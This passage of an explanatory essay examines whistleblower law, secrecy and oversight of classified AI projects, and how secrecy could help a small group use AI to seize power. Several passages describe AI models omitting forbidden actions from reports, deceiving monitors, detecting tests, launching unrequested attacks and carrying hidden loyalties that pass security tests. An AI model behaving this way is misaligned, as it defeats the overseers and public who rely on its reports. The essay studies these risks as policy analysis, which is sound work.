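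A separate law protects intelligence staff, and Congress extended it to contractors in 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections* lists the people government employees may tell, including the director of national intelligence, the head of their agency, the relevant inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees and their members. The list for contractors is similar. An employee or contractor may report a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The law therefore lets them report such a danger without showing that anyone has acted illegally.

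Under the U.S. Code, this protection applies even if an agency official asks the contractor to punish the employee, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If an official merely asked the company to remove her from the project, the company would have no excuse for doing so, though a valid order might give it one.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives her a formal route to Congress. She takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general passes it to the agency head, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but she must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.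 The original Act did not protect anyone from reprisal.

Her finding might not count as an urgent concern, which must relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. An agency lawyer could argue that a fault in a company's unfinished model is a technical matter. Until recently that argument might have stopped the report, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains, Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what qualifies.

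Officials could also dismiss her warning as a policy disagreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* says the protections don't cover differences of opinion over policy, strategy or analysis unless there is a reasonable concern about legality. The conclusion she most wants someone to act on may be "We should not deploy this model yet," but that sounds more like an opinion than a factual claim such as "The model is leaving forbidden actions out of its reports" does.

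### The power to take away a clearance

The agency can revoke the employee's clearance, which ends her work on the project without dismissing her. The company then has no cleared work for her and can let her go for that reason alone.

Courts have mostly refused to review security clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington state until the Navy denied him a clearance and removed him from his job. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the denial was justified. It said that granting a clearance is at the executive branch's discretion unless Congress specifically says otherwise. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court applied the same rule to an employee who said he had lost his clearance because he was a whistleblower.

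President Obama tried to close this gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. It banned retaliatory clearance decisions and other reprisals against intelligence employees, and let them ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review. Congress later put most of this into statute but didn't let judges review the clearance decisions. The engineer can have her complaint investigated by a panel from outside her agency, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, which the head of the agency that took away her clearance may reject.

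There is a reasonable argument for barring judges from reviewing an agency's decision that an employee is a security risk. The agency knows much more than a judge about what makes someone a risk, and it may have intelligence about the employee that it can't safely show her. But the same rule would protect an official who invented a security concern to get rid of her.

### Inside a special access programme

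An employee who wants to report a danger in a special access programme must tell someone who has access to that programme. An inspector general or intelligence committee member whom she could otherwise tell may not have it, and she may be unable to explain why they need it without revealing the programme's secrets. The Defense Department can limit reporting on its most sensitive programmes to the leaders of a few congressional defence committees, not the intelligence committees that the 1998 Act was written for.

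Compartmentalisation also weakens her evidence. She can see that the model omits actions from its summaries. Another engineer knows that the model can change a live system's code, and a third knows that the human checks are late. Each of them could honestly report a small problem, but the law requires a substantial and specific danger, which only someone who knew all three facts could describe.

Officials could also silence her less visibly, by leaving her clearance in place but deciding that she no longer needs to know about the programme. She would keep her salary but lose access to the logs. Federal law bans that too if it is a reprisal, but to prove it she would need evidence and witnesses from inside a programme she could no longer access.

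### If she tells the press

In either classified position, she could face up to ten years in prison on each charge under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors must prove that the information related to the national defence and that the government closely guarded it. They don't have to show that the disclosure harmed anyone, and she can't argue in her defence that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a news site a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison in 2018.

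An ordinary employee in California would probably be safe from this law if the government had no part in her work, because a company's own findings are not normally secrets the government guards. Her position could be less clear if the model was under confidential government review at the time.

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence either, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer who had given documents to a newspaper. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work without authority, whether or not it does damage. For most other civil servants and government contractors, prosecutors have to show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years, much less than in the United States. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the British government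 on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive concerns, but the National Security Act 2023 introduced neither.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is much more generous to ordinary employees. It covers contractors, and it can protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report violations of its rules. But the directive leaves national security to member countries and doesn't override their rules on classified information. An engineer at a European AI company might therefore have a right to warn the public about a model, but lose that right once the model became a military secret.

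### What employees have said in the open

The best-known public warnings from inside AI companies began with a dispute over contracts. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after the press covered its exit agreements.

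In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 later put part of the first request into law, but no American law has done so for the second.

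The dispute revealed that OpenAI had been using equity to keep former staff quiet, though the letter didn't reveal a danger in any particular model. Senator Grassley's office says he wrote to Sam Altman about the company's agreements the year before he introduced his bill.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people. His post said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Axios reported that it had more than 115 million views within days. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity would vest, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment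 science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. His most specific observation was that models detect when people are testing them, which he called "a daily fact of working with these AIs". His testimony is useful, but it consists of an opinion and a general description, which readers can't check as they can a published test.

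Coxon's warning may still have had some effect. Reuters linked it to growing alarm in the week before senators' negotiations over AI rules became public. But industry leaders had also just called for a slower pace, so it isn't clear how much difference his warning made.

In a classified project, Coxon could have resigned and probably could have said that he feared for humanity, but he would have had to be careful about saying more. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit what they write about their work for government review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he had published without that review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Coxon's remark about models recognising tests would have needed approval if he had learned it from a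 classified model. Hubinger's reply probably would have needed approval too, because it described the state of the project's safety work.

The public could then have learned that a worried researcher had left, but not what worried him, and no colleague could have confirmed his concerns. Officials could have replied that he had seen only part of the work, which might be true in a compartmentalised project.

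### How well do the cleared channels work?

The case against letting employees decide for themselves what to publish is serious. Someone who sees one part of a secret project can't know what an adversary might learn by combining her information with other sources. If the engineer published her logs, readers would learn that the model deceives its monitors, but also which tricks the monitors miss. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court later found that Congress had not authorised this. But Snowden also took a huge number of documents about other matters. The House Intelligence Committee said in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

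Cleared channels avoid this trade-off when they work. An inspector general can read the complete logs, interview the engineer's colleagues and find out what the model is connected to, which a journalist could not easily do. Reporting to an inspector general may also be better than reporting to a state official who has no access to the company's systems and little technical help.

The most famous success came in 2019, when an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, after Justice Department lawyers said it didn't concern an intelligence activity. The inspector general told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it within weeks. It led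 to Trump's first impeachment. The channel worked, but only after the inspector general insisted on using it, and Trump dismissed him the following year.

An older NSA case is closer to the engineer's because it involved a technical system. In 2002, several former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a project to analyse intercepted communications. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the investigators. Their classified audit supported much of the complaint, and the NSA later abandoned the project. But Drake also spoke to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The audit suggests that investigators with security clearances can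 understand a technical complaint and agree with it, but the prosecution gave later employees a reason to worry about the consequences of helping them.

The figures on reprisals are discouraging but incomplete. In 2018, The Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review by the intelligence community's inspector general of 190 reprisal complaints in six agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in only one, which took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were surely unfounded, and some were still open, so the review doesn't show that agencies wrongly rejected nearly all of them. But an employee deciding whether to speak up will see odds of about one in 200, and the figures leave out people who stay silent.

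There is less evidence on whether reports lead anyone to fix the problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2020 that six intelligence inspectors general had received 5,794 complaints over two years and opened 960 investigations. These numbers cover everything from timesheet fraud to abuse of power and don't show how often an agency changed what it was doing. The average investigation took between 113 and 410 days, depending on the office. By the time an investigator at the slowest office confirmed the engineer's finding, the company might have replaced the model with a new one that the old model had helped train.

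## Can Congress, the courts and the press check what they may not see?

An insider's warning about a secret AI project helps only if the people who receive it can understand and act on it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a national-security lawyer in the White House, expects this to get harder as governments use more AI. In Just Security, she calls the problem a "double black box". The outer box is national-security decision-making, which outsiders can't observe because much of it is classified. The inner box is an AI system whose users and even programmers often can't tell how it reached a recommendation.

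Her argument starts from a weakness that existed before AI. Because the public can't see the secrets, it relies on Congress, the courts and internal watchdogs to make sure that officials obey the law, make sensible decisions, give reasons for them and answer for mistakes. But Congress has few staff with the right expertise, and judges largely defer to the executive branch. If an intelligence agency used a model to choose people for surveillance and it chose the wrong ones, an overseer would first have to get the classified file, then work out whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the analyst who trusted it, which the agency itself might not know.

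Deeks thinks people who work in secret are prone to sloppiness and groupthink, even if they aren't malicious. She thinks outsiders with different aims help to correct this.

She would like Congress to pass a law on high-risk national-security AI, modelled on the one for covert action. Failing that, Congress could require regular reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations, or set up a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Government lawyers could review risky tools before anyone uses them. She also looks for help from foreign allies, state governments and technology companies, which have some influence over the federal government because it needs their information or infrastructure.

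Events since she wrote support some of this. Britain's AI Security Institute has published findings about American models while its American counterpart stays silent. Technology companies look like a weaker check because the government can also influence them, as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed.

### Who in Congress gets to know

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but agencies and committee rules limit what they see. Most intelligence goes only to the House and Senate intelligence committees. For especially sensitive covert action, the president may tell only the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. Briefings for this "Gang of Eight" usually exclude staff.

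Senator Jay Rockefeller's experience shows how little such a briefing can achieve. In July 2003, Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney after officials told him about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote by hand because he couldn't show the letter to a typist. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that without staff or counsel he could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope, and the surveillance continued despite his concerns.

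A legislator who heard about a dangerous AI model this way would be in a similar position. If officials said that a model had launched unrequested attacks in 29% of tests, the legislator would need an engineer to explain whether the model or the test's design was mainly responsible. Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. The few people who have both a clearance and experience with frontier models can presumably earn far more in industry.

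Committees can do much better with time and staff. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent about five years investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and went through more than six million pages of records. They found that the agency had misled the White House and Congress about how brutal its methods were and how well they worked. But the agency's inspector general confirmed that CIA employees had improperly searched computers the staff were using. The public got only a summary of the report, in 2014.

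### What the new majority can demand

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 258 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to WSOC-TV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. From January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Their announced priorities are mostly the Trump family's finances, government contracts, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran, and AI testing has not been prominent. The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, wants to see the target list for Iran and learn who made the decisions. That could lead to questions about military AI.

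The White House acted before the new Congress met. On 16 November the president's counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14438. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) explains that contractors must now tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also withhold whatever officials decide is protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. A company that refuses could lose its contracts.

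This order covers frontier AI developers that sell to the government. If officials won't explain what they asked a developer to change before a release, a congressional committee might ask the developer instead, but the order obstructs this. The order could also cover discussions unrelated to a contract. Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* were unsure whether it covers export licensing, the area of law the government used against Anthropic in June.

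The order can't cancel a subpoena. Jamie Raskin, who will lead the House Judiciary Committee, said it has "all the force of an inter-office memo". He may be right about the law, but a company with large federal contracts could still wait for instructions, and the order sets no deadline for giving them. The White House argues that contractors who answer on their own could expose privileged information, including communications about national security. That could happen, but the order lets the officials under investigation decide first what is privileged.

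Disputes over congressional subpoenas can outlast the circumstances that prompted them. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021, when a different president was in office.

### The letter about the president's chatbots

A letter from October 2026 illustrates what legislators can get without subpoena power. Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Trump after *TIME* reported that he had spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He had reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

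In their letter, Raskin and Garcia argued that official questions to chatbots, and the answers, are presidential records that the law requires the White House to keep. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on ten areas, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). These included Trump's own use of chatbots, the limits on entering classified information and whether outsiders could read the conversations. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. Raskin and Garcia were in the minority and could not compel a fuller answer.

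There is little evidence that Grok affected the decision. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* points out that nothing shows the chatbot determined the operation. The letter also raised a deadly American strike on an Iranian school and a misidentified Chinese ship, but neither case shows that Grok played a role. Congress would need the records to confirm or dismiss these suspicions.

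Even a complete transcript of the president's exchange with Grok would not show why Grok answered as it did, or whether anyone at xAI had adjusted it to favour a policy. To find out, a committee would need the company's instructions to the model and perhaps its training records. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that several federal agencies use Grok, so xAI would probably have to notify the White House before replying to the committee. If anyone had typed secrets into the chatbot, parts of the transcript would also be classified.

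### The accident report that judges never read

Courts can order the government to produce evidence, but the state secrets privilege lets officials refuse if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The case arose from the 1948 crash of an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even for the trial judge to read in private.

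The Supreme Court sided with the government. It held that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and that a judge must decide whether the claim is justified. But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger to military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, and the privilege then holds however much the other side needs the evidence. The justices accepted the claim without reading the report. The widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

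In 2000, Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found the declassified report through the internet. It showed that an engine had caught fire, that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields its own orders required, and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. These facts would have helped the widows prove negligence. The report contained no technical details of the secret equipment.

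A federal appeals court was less sure than most commentators that the Air Force lied to avoid embarrassment. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), it rejected the families' claim of fraud, partly because officials in the early Cold War could have thought that details of how a B-29 worked were sensitive. Whatever the officials' motive, a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have looked for a way to give the widows the maintenance findings and keep the rest secret.

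The government can also use the privilege in lawsuits between private parties. Five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, Jeppesen Dataplan, which they said had helped the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The government intervened and claimed the privilege, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. Someone harmed by an AI model that a company built for an intelligence agency could meet the same obstacle.

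Judges also defer to officials in public-records cases, such as Protect Democracy's suit over the AI testing framework. In 1974 Congress gave judges the power to inspect classified records privately, but they give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of the harm disclosure would cause, and often don't inspect the records themselves. The Supreme Court has also urged restraint over unclassified internal records. CBS News' *Supreme Court halts lower court orders requiring DOGE to hand over information* describes a 2025 order calling for "judicial deference and restraint" over internal executive communications. Judges have reason to defer, since they rarely know what a foreign spy could infer from one more document. But in *Reynolds*, deference left the defendant to decide what evidence the court could see.

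### Watchdogs the president can dismiss

Inspectors general and privacy officials work inside the executive branch, so they can often read what judges and legislators can't, but they depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening, including the Defense Department's. The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

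Inspector general offices still have investigators and legal powers. But a new inspector general knows what happened to the last one, and the defence secretary can already stop an investigation that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, though Congress must be told.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in worse condition. This five-member body reviews counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones, and reports on whether they protect people's rights. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. That left one member, and the board needs three to make formal decisions. Among those dismissed was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist with technical knowledge that few others in the oversight system had.

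Felten and another member, Travis LeBlanc, sued and won in May 2025. In July, three appeals judges suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025). They reasoned that Congress must explicitly limit the president's power to dismiss such officials and had not done so here, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. In November 2026 the members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intention to limit that power by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

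Their chances look poor because earlier in 2026, as CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes, the Supreme Court struck down the protection against removal for members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though Congress had written that one explicitly into law. The privacy board's staff can still publish reports. But its mandate covers counterterrorism, so even at full strength it could examine only a small part of the government's use of frontier AI, and no comparable board exists for the rest.

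### What the secret court heard about phone records

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records is the best-documented case of Congress, the courts and the press all dealing with one secret programme. After the September 2001 attacks, the agency began collecting records of which numbers Americans called, when and for how long, but not what they said. At first it did so on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection. The court's judges hear surveillance applications in secret, usually from the government alone. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant" to an investigation. It argued that everyone's records were relevant because some of them would lead to terrorists.

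The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*. The court relied on the condition that analysts could search the records only for numbers they had reasonable, specific grounds to suspect were linked to particular terrorist groups.

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this condition from the start. Every day the NSA automatically compared new phone records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11%, had met the required standard. The agency had assured the court that it checked foreign numbers against the standard before adding them to the list. The Justice Department's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) admitted that the agency's descriptions of the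 process were inaccurate.

Judge Reggie Walton, who ruled for the dismissed privacy board members 16 years later, called it "what appears to be a flagrant violation" in an order later described by Courthouse News. The NSA said that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Its lawyers and engineers had used the same words for different things, and neither group noticed. The system was an ordinary database, which is far easier to understand than a frontier AI model.

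On 2 March, Walton found that the NSA had violated the privacy rules "frequently and systemically". Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV* describes parts of his ruling as caustic. He made the agency seek the court's approval before each search, except in emergencies where lives were at risk. But he let the programme continue, and later in 2009 the court let the agency approve its own searches again.

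Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The government prepared a classified explanation of the programme for members, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, so some members may have voted without knowing what they were renewing. Senator Ron Wyden, who did know, could only warn in general terms that Americans would be stunned by how the government interpreted the law. In March 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but could not say so without revealing a secret.

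Three months later *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked, and the law changed within two years. Earlier challenges to secret surveillance had failed because nobody could prove that the government had collected their data. The leaked order named a Verizon company that served the American Civil Liberties Union, so the group could sue, and in May 2015 an appeals court held that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The next month Congress banned bulk collection under that section and left the records with the phone companies. It also told the secret court to appoint outside experts to argue important cases, and required officials to review the court's significant opinions for release.

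The privacy board had meanwhile tested the claim that the programme kept Americans safe. Officials had said that NSA surveillance helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. After classified briefings, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) recommended ending the collection. Two of the five members dissented, and they reasonably argued that records can be useful without stopping a plot, for instance by quickly showing that a foreign suspect has no American contacts. The board was able to publish a 238-page assessment of a secret programme, but only after the leak, and it had had no members between 2008 and 2012.

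### Violations that secret overseers did stop

The phone-records case also provides the best evidence that secret oversight can work. Walton's court learned of the violations, restricted the NSA and demanded more reports four years before the public heard about them. In 2011 another judge on the court, John Bates, found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year under a different programme. He ruled that the NSA's procedures violated the Constitution, and the agency changed them.

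More recent figures are also encouraging. FBI searches for Americans' information in data collected under section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The figures come from a 2026 report by the privacy board's staff, as summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which argues for renewing the programme. The staff credited the fall to reforms by Congress and the agencies, but worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. The secret court also limited how the NSA shares information about Americans when vetting travellers, after an outside expert pointed out the privacy risk.

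So cleared overseers can find violations and stop them. But in both 2009 and 2011 the court depended on the government to admit what it had been doing, and in 2011 Bates complained that this was the third substantial misrepresentation in less than three years. The judges were also better at enforcing the programme's rules than at asking whether it should exist. They renewed the phone programme for seven years before one of them wrote a full opinion explaining why it was legal, in August 2013, after the leak. Some of the later success also depended on openness, since published court opinions about the FBI's improper searches helped persuade Congress to tighten the rules.

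The government's private reviews of frontier AI have less oversight than the phone programme had. Officials don't need a judge's approval for their decisions about a model, and the reviews are based on a presidential order instead of a statute that Congress must periodically renew. Violations would also be harder for an overseer to count. The NSA's rule about phone numbers was precise enough for people to determine that about 89% of the alert list had failed it, but the rules for AI reviews are secret and may be less precise.

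### What reporters can find without documents

American courts rarely stop newspapers from printing secrets, and in 1971 the Supreme Court let them publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Reporters' sources have much less protection. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had mostly barred prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. But in November 2026 an appeals court blocked the administration from searching a large set of journalists' LinkedIn records in a national-security leak investigation, because the search would have exposed unrelated sources, according to Political Wire's *Appeals Court Hands Trump Setback in Leak Probe* (2026).

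Reporters can learn a good deal about secret projects from outside. In the 2000s, hobbyists who logged aircraft registrations at airports helped journalists trace the CIA's secret prisoner flights. Satellite images and power permits for data centres can similarly suggest how much computing an AI developer is building, but they can't show whether an unreleased model deceives its operators. Reporters need an insider to tell them that, and the insider may be an official who reveals only what makes the project look good.

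A source's account may not be enough to prove what a secret program does without a document. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' phone calls. Its sources were anonymous, two of the phone companies it had named denied taking part, and the paper later said it couldn't confirm their involvement. That July a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a lawsuit over the records by the writer Studs Terkel and others, because the state secrets privilege prevented them from proving that AT&T had handed over their records. Snowden supplied a document in 2013, when he leaked a four-page court order.

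## How could secrecy help a small group gain power through AI?

A coup can fail because the people needed to carry it out refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They wrote the report for Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. They focus on future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. If AI could also replace the soldiers and officials, a small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officers.

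No army today can do without people, so the argument depends on how much of their work AI can take over. But the danger would start to grow well before AI replaced every soldier, since a plotter would have fewer people to persuade. Secrecy makes a plot easier by keeping the remaining people from finding out what they are part of.

### AI that obeys whoever is in charge

The first of the report's three risk factors is an AI workforce loyal to the people in office. Suppose a defence minister asks for systems that carry out every order from the top of the ministry. A soldier is supposed to refuse a plainly illegal order, but these systems would refuse one only if they had been trained to. In peacetime, leaving out that training might look like a technical detail.

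Most of the evidence about whom a military AI obeys would be in its contract, training instructions and test results. If officials classified all three, few people would know if nobody had prepared the system to refuse illegal orders. If the contract were public, legislators and reporters might notice, because they could read it and ask how the system would handle such orders.

The Intercept, a news site, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Many pages are heavily redacted. By September 2026, the government had produced only one contract for work on classified networks, OpenAI's.

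According to *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026), the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a system that would rarely refuse a request. An army has an ordinary reason to want this, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to it. But a model that never refuses anything would also suit someone planning a coup. To judge whether the request was ordinary or dangerous, an outsider would need to know which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove and whether the model would still refuse a clearly illegal order.

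Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would help partly because more engineers, with different employers, would see what the government had asked for. Secrecy reduces this benefit if the engineers aren't allowed to discuss those requests with each other.

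### Hidden loyalties

A system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to serve everyone but secretly favours one person or group. In the report's example, military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model has such a loyalty.

Outside auditors, researchers at rival companies and engineers on the project are the people most likely to discover a hidden loyalty in an AI model, but they all need close access to the model. A hidden loyalty is probably harder to find than ordinary misalignment because someone has deliberately concealed it. Classification would leave the search to a small group of cleared people, and whoever concealed the loyalty might have helped choose them.

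A trusted body has promoted a method with a suspected hidden weakness before, in cryptography. In 2006, NIST, the US standards institute, published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. It included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method the NSA had promoted.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step the generator multiplies both by a secret number *r*. It publishes most of the result *r*Q as its random output, and uses *r*P to produce the next secret number. Normally nobody can get from one to the other. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Then:

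*d* × (*r*Q) = *r* × (*d*Q) = *r*P

That person can calculate the next secret number from the output and predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both of Microsoft, presented this problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. About 32 bytes of output would be enough for the attack. The researchers needed no secret documents, because the standard was public. They were careful not to accuse anyone of planting the weakness, since they couldn't tell whether anybody knew *d*.

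NIST nevertheless left the method in its standard for years. In September 2013, news organisations reported that documents from Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards, and *The New York Times* linked those efforts to this method. NIST then advised people to stop using it, and dropped it the following year. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

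The mathematics shows that someone could have had a back door, but no one has proven that the NSA knew *d* or used it to read anyone's messages. Suspicion is reasonable because the agency supplied the points and could have chosen them in a way that ruled out a hidden relationship.

The case gives some support to openness, but also to doubts about how well it works. Outsiders found the possible weakness about a year after publication, but the standards body acted only six years later, after a leak. A hidden loyalty in an AI model could be harder to discover, because no one can yet read a model's weights the way Shumow and Ferguson read two lines of algebra. It would be unwise to rely on an intelligence agency alone to certify that a model has no hidden loyalties, though the NSA's part in reviewing frontier models is not evidence that it would tamper with one.

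### Exclusive access

The third risk factor is that a few senior people might have powerful AI that nobody else can use. They could use it for persuasion, planning and hacking to increase their influence until a coup became possible.

Some exclusive access to AI models is normal, because developers use their models before releasing them and trusted partners now receive some models early. Secrecy makes exclusive access more dangerous by hiding how much more capable these models are than the ones available to everyone else. If Congress knew that an agency had a system far better at hacking than anything on sale, it could demand limits on the system's use or pay for better defences. Rival developers are well placed to notice such a gap because they know what is technically possible. A company's own staff might notice from its records who was using the system and for what.

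Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable systems with several stakeholders. For example, a legislature's auditors might look for abuses with the same model the executive branch uses. But each additional user creates another opportunity for theft or misuse, so sharing access conflicts with the security case for restricting it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought publicly over who decides what a military AI may do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and some intelligence work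 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's control.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

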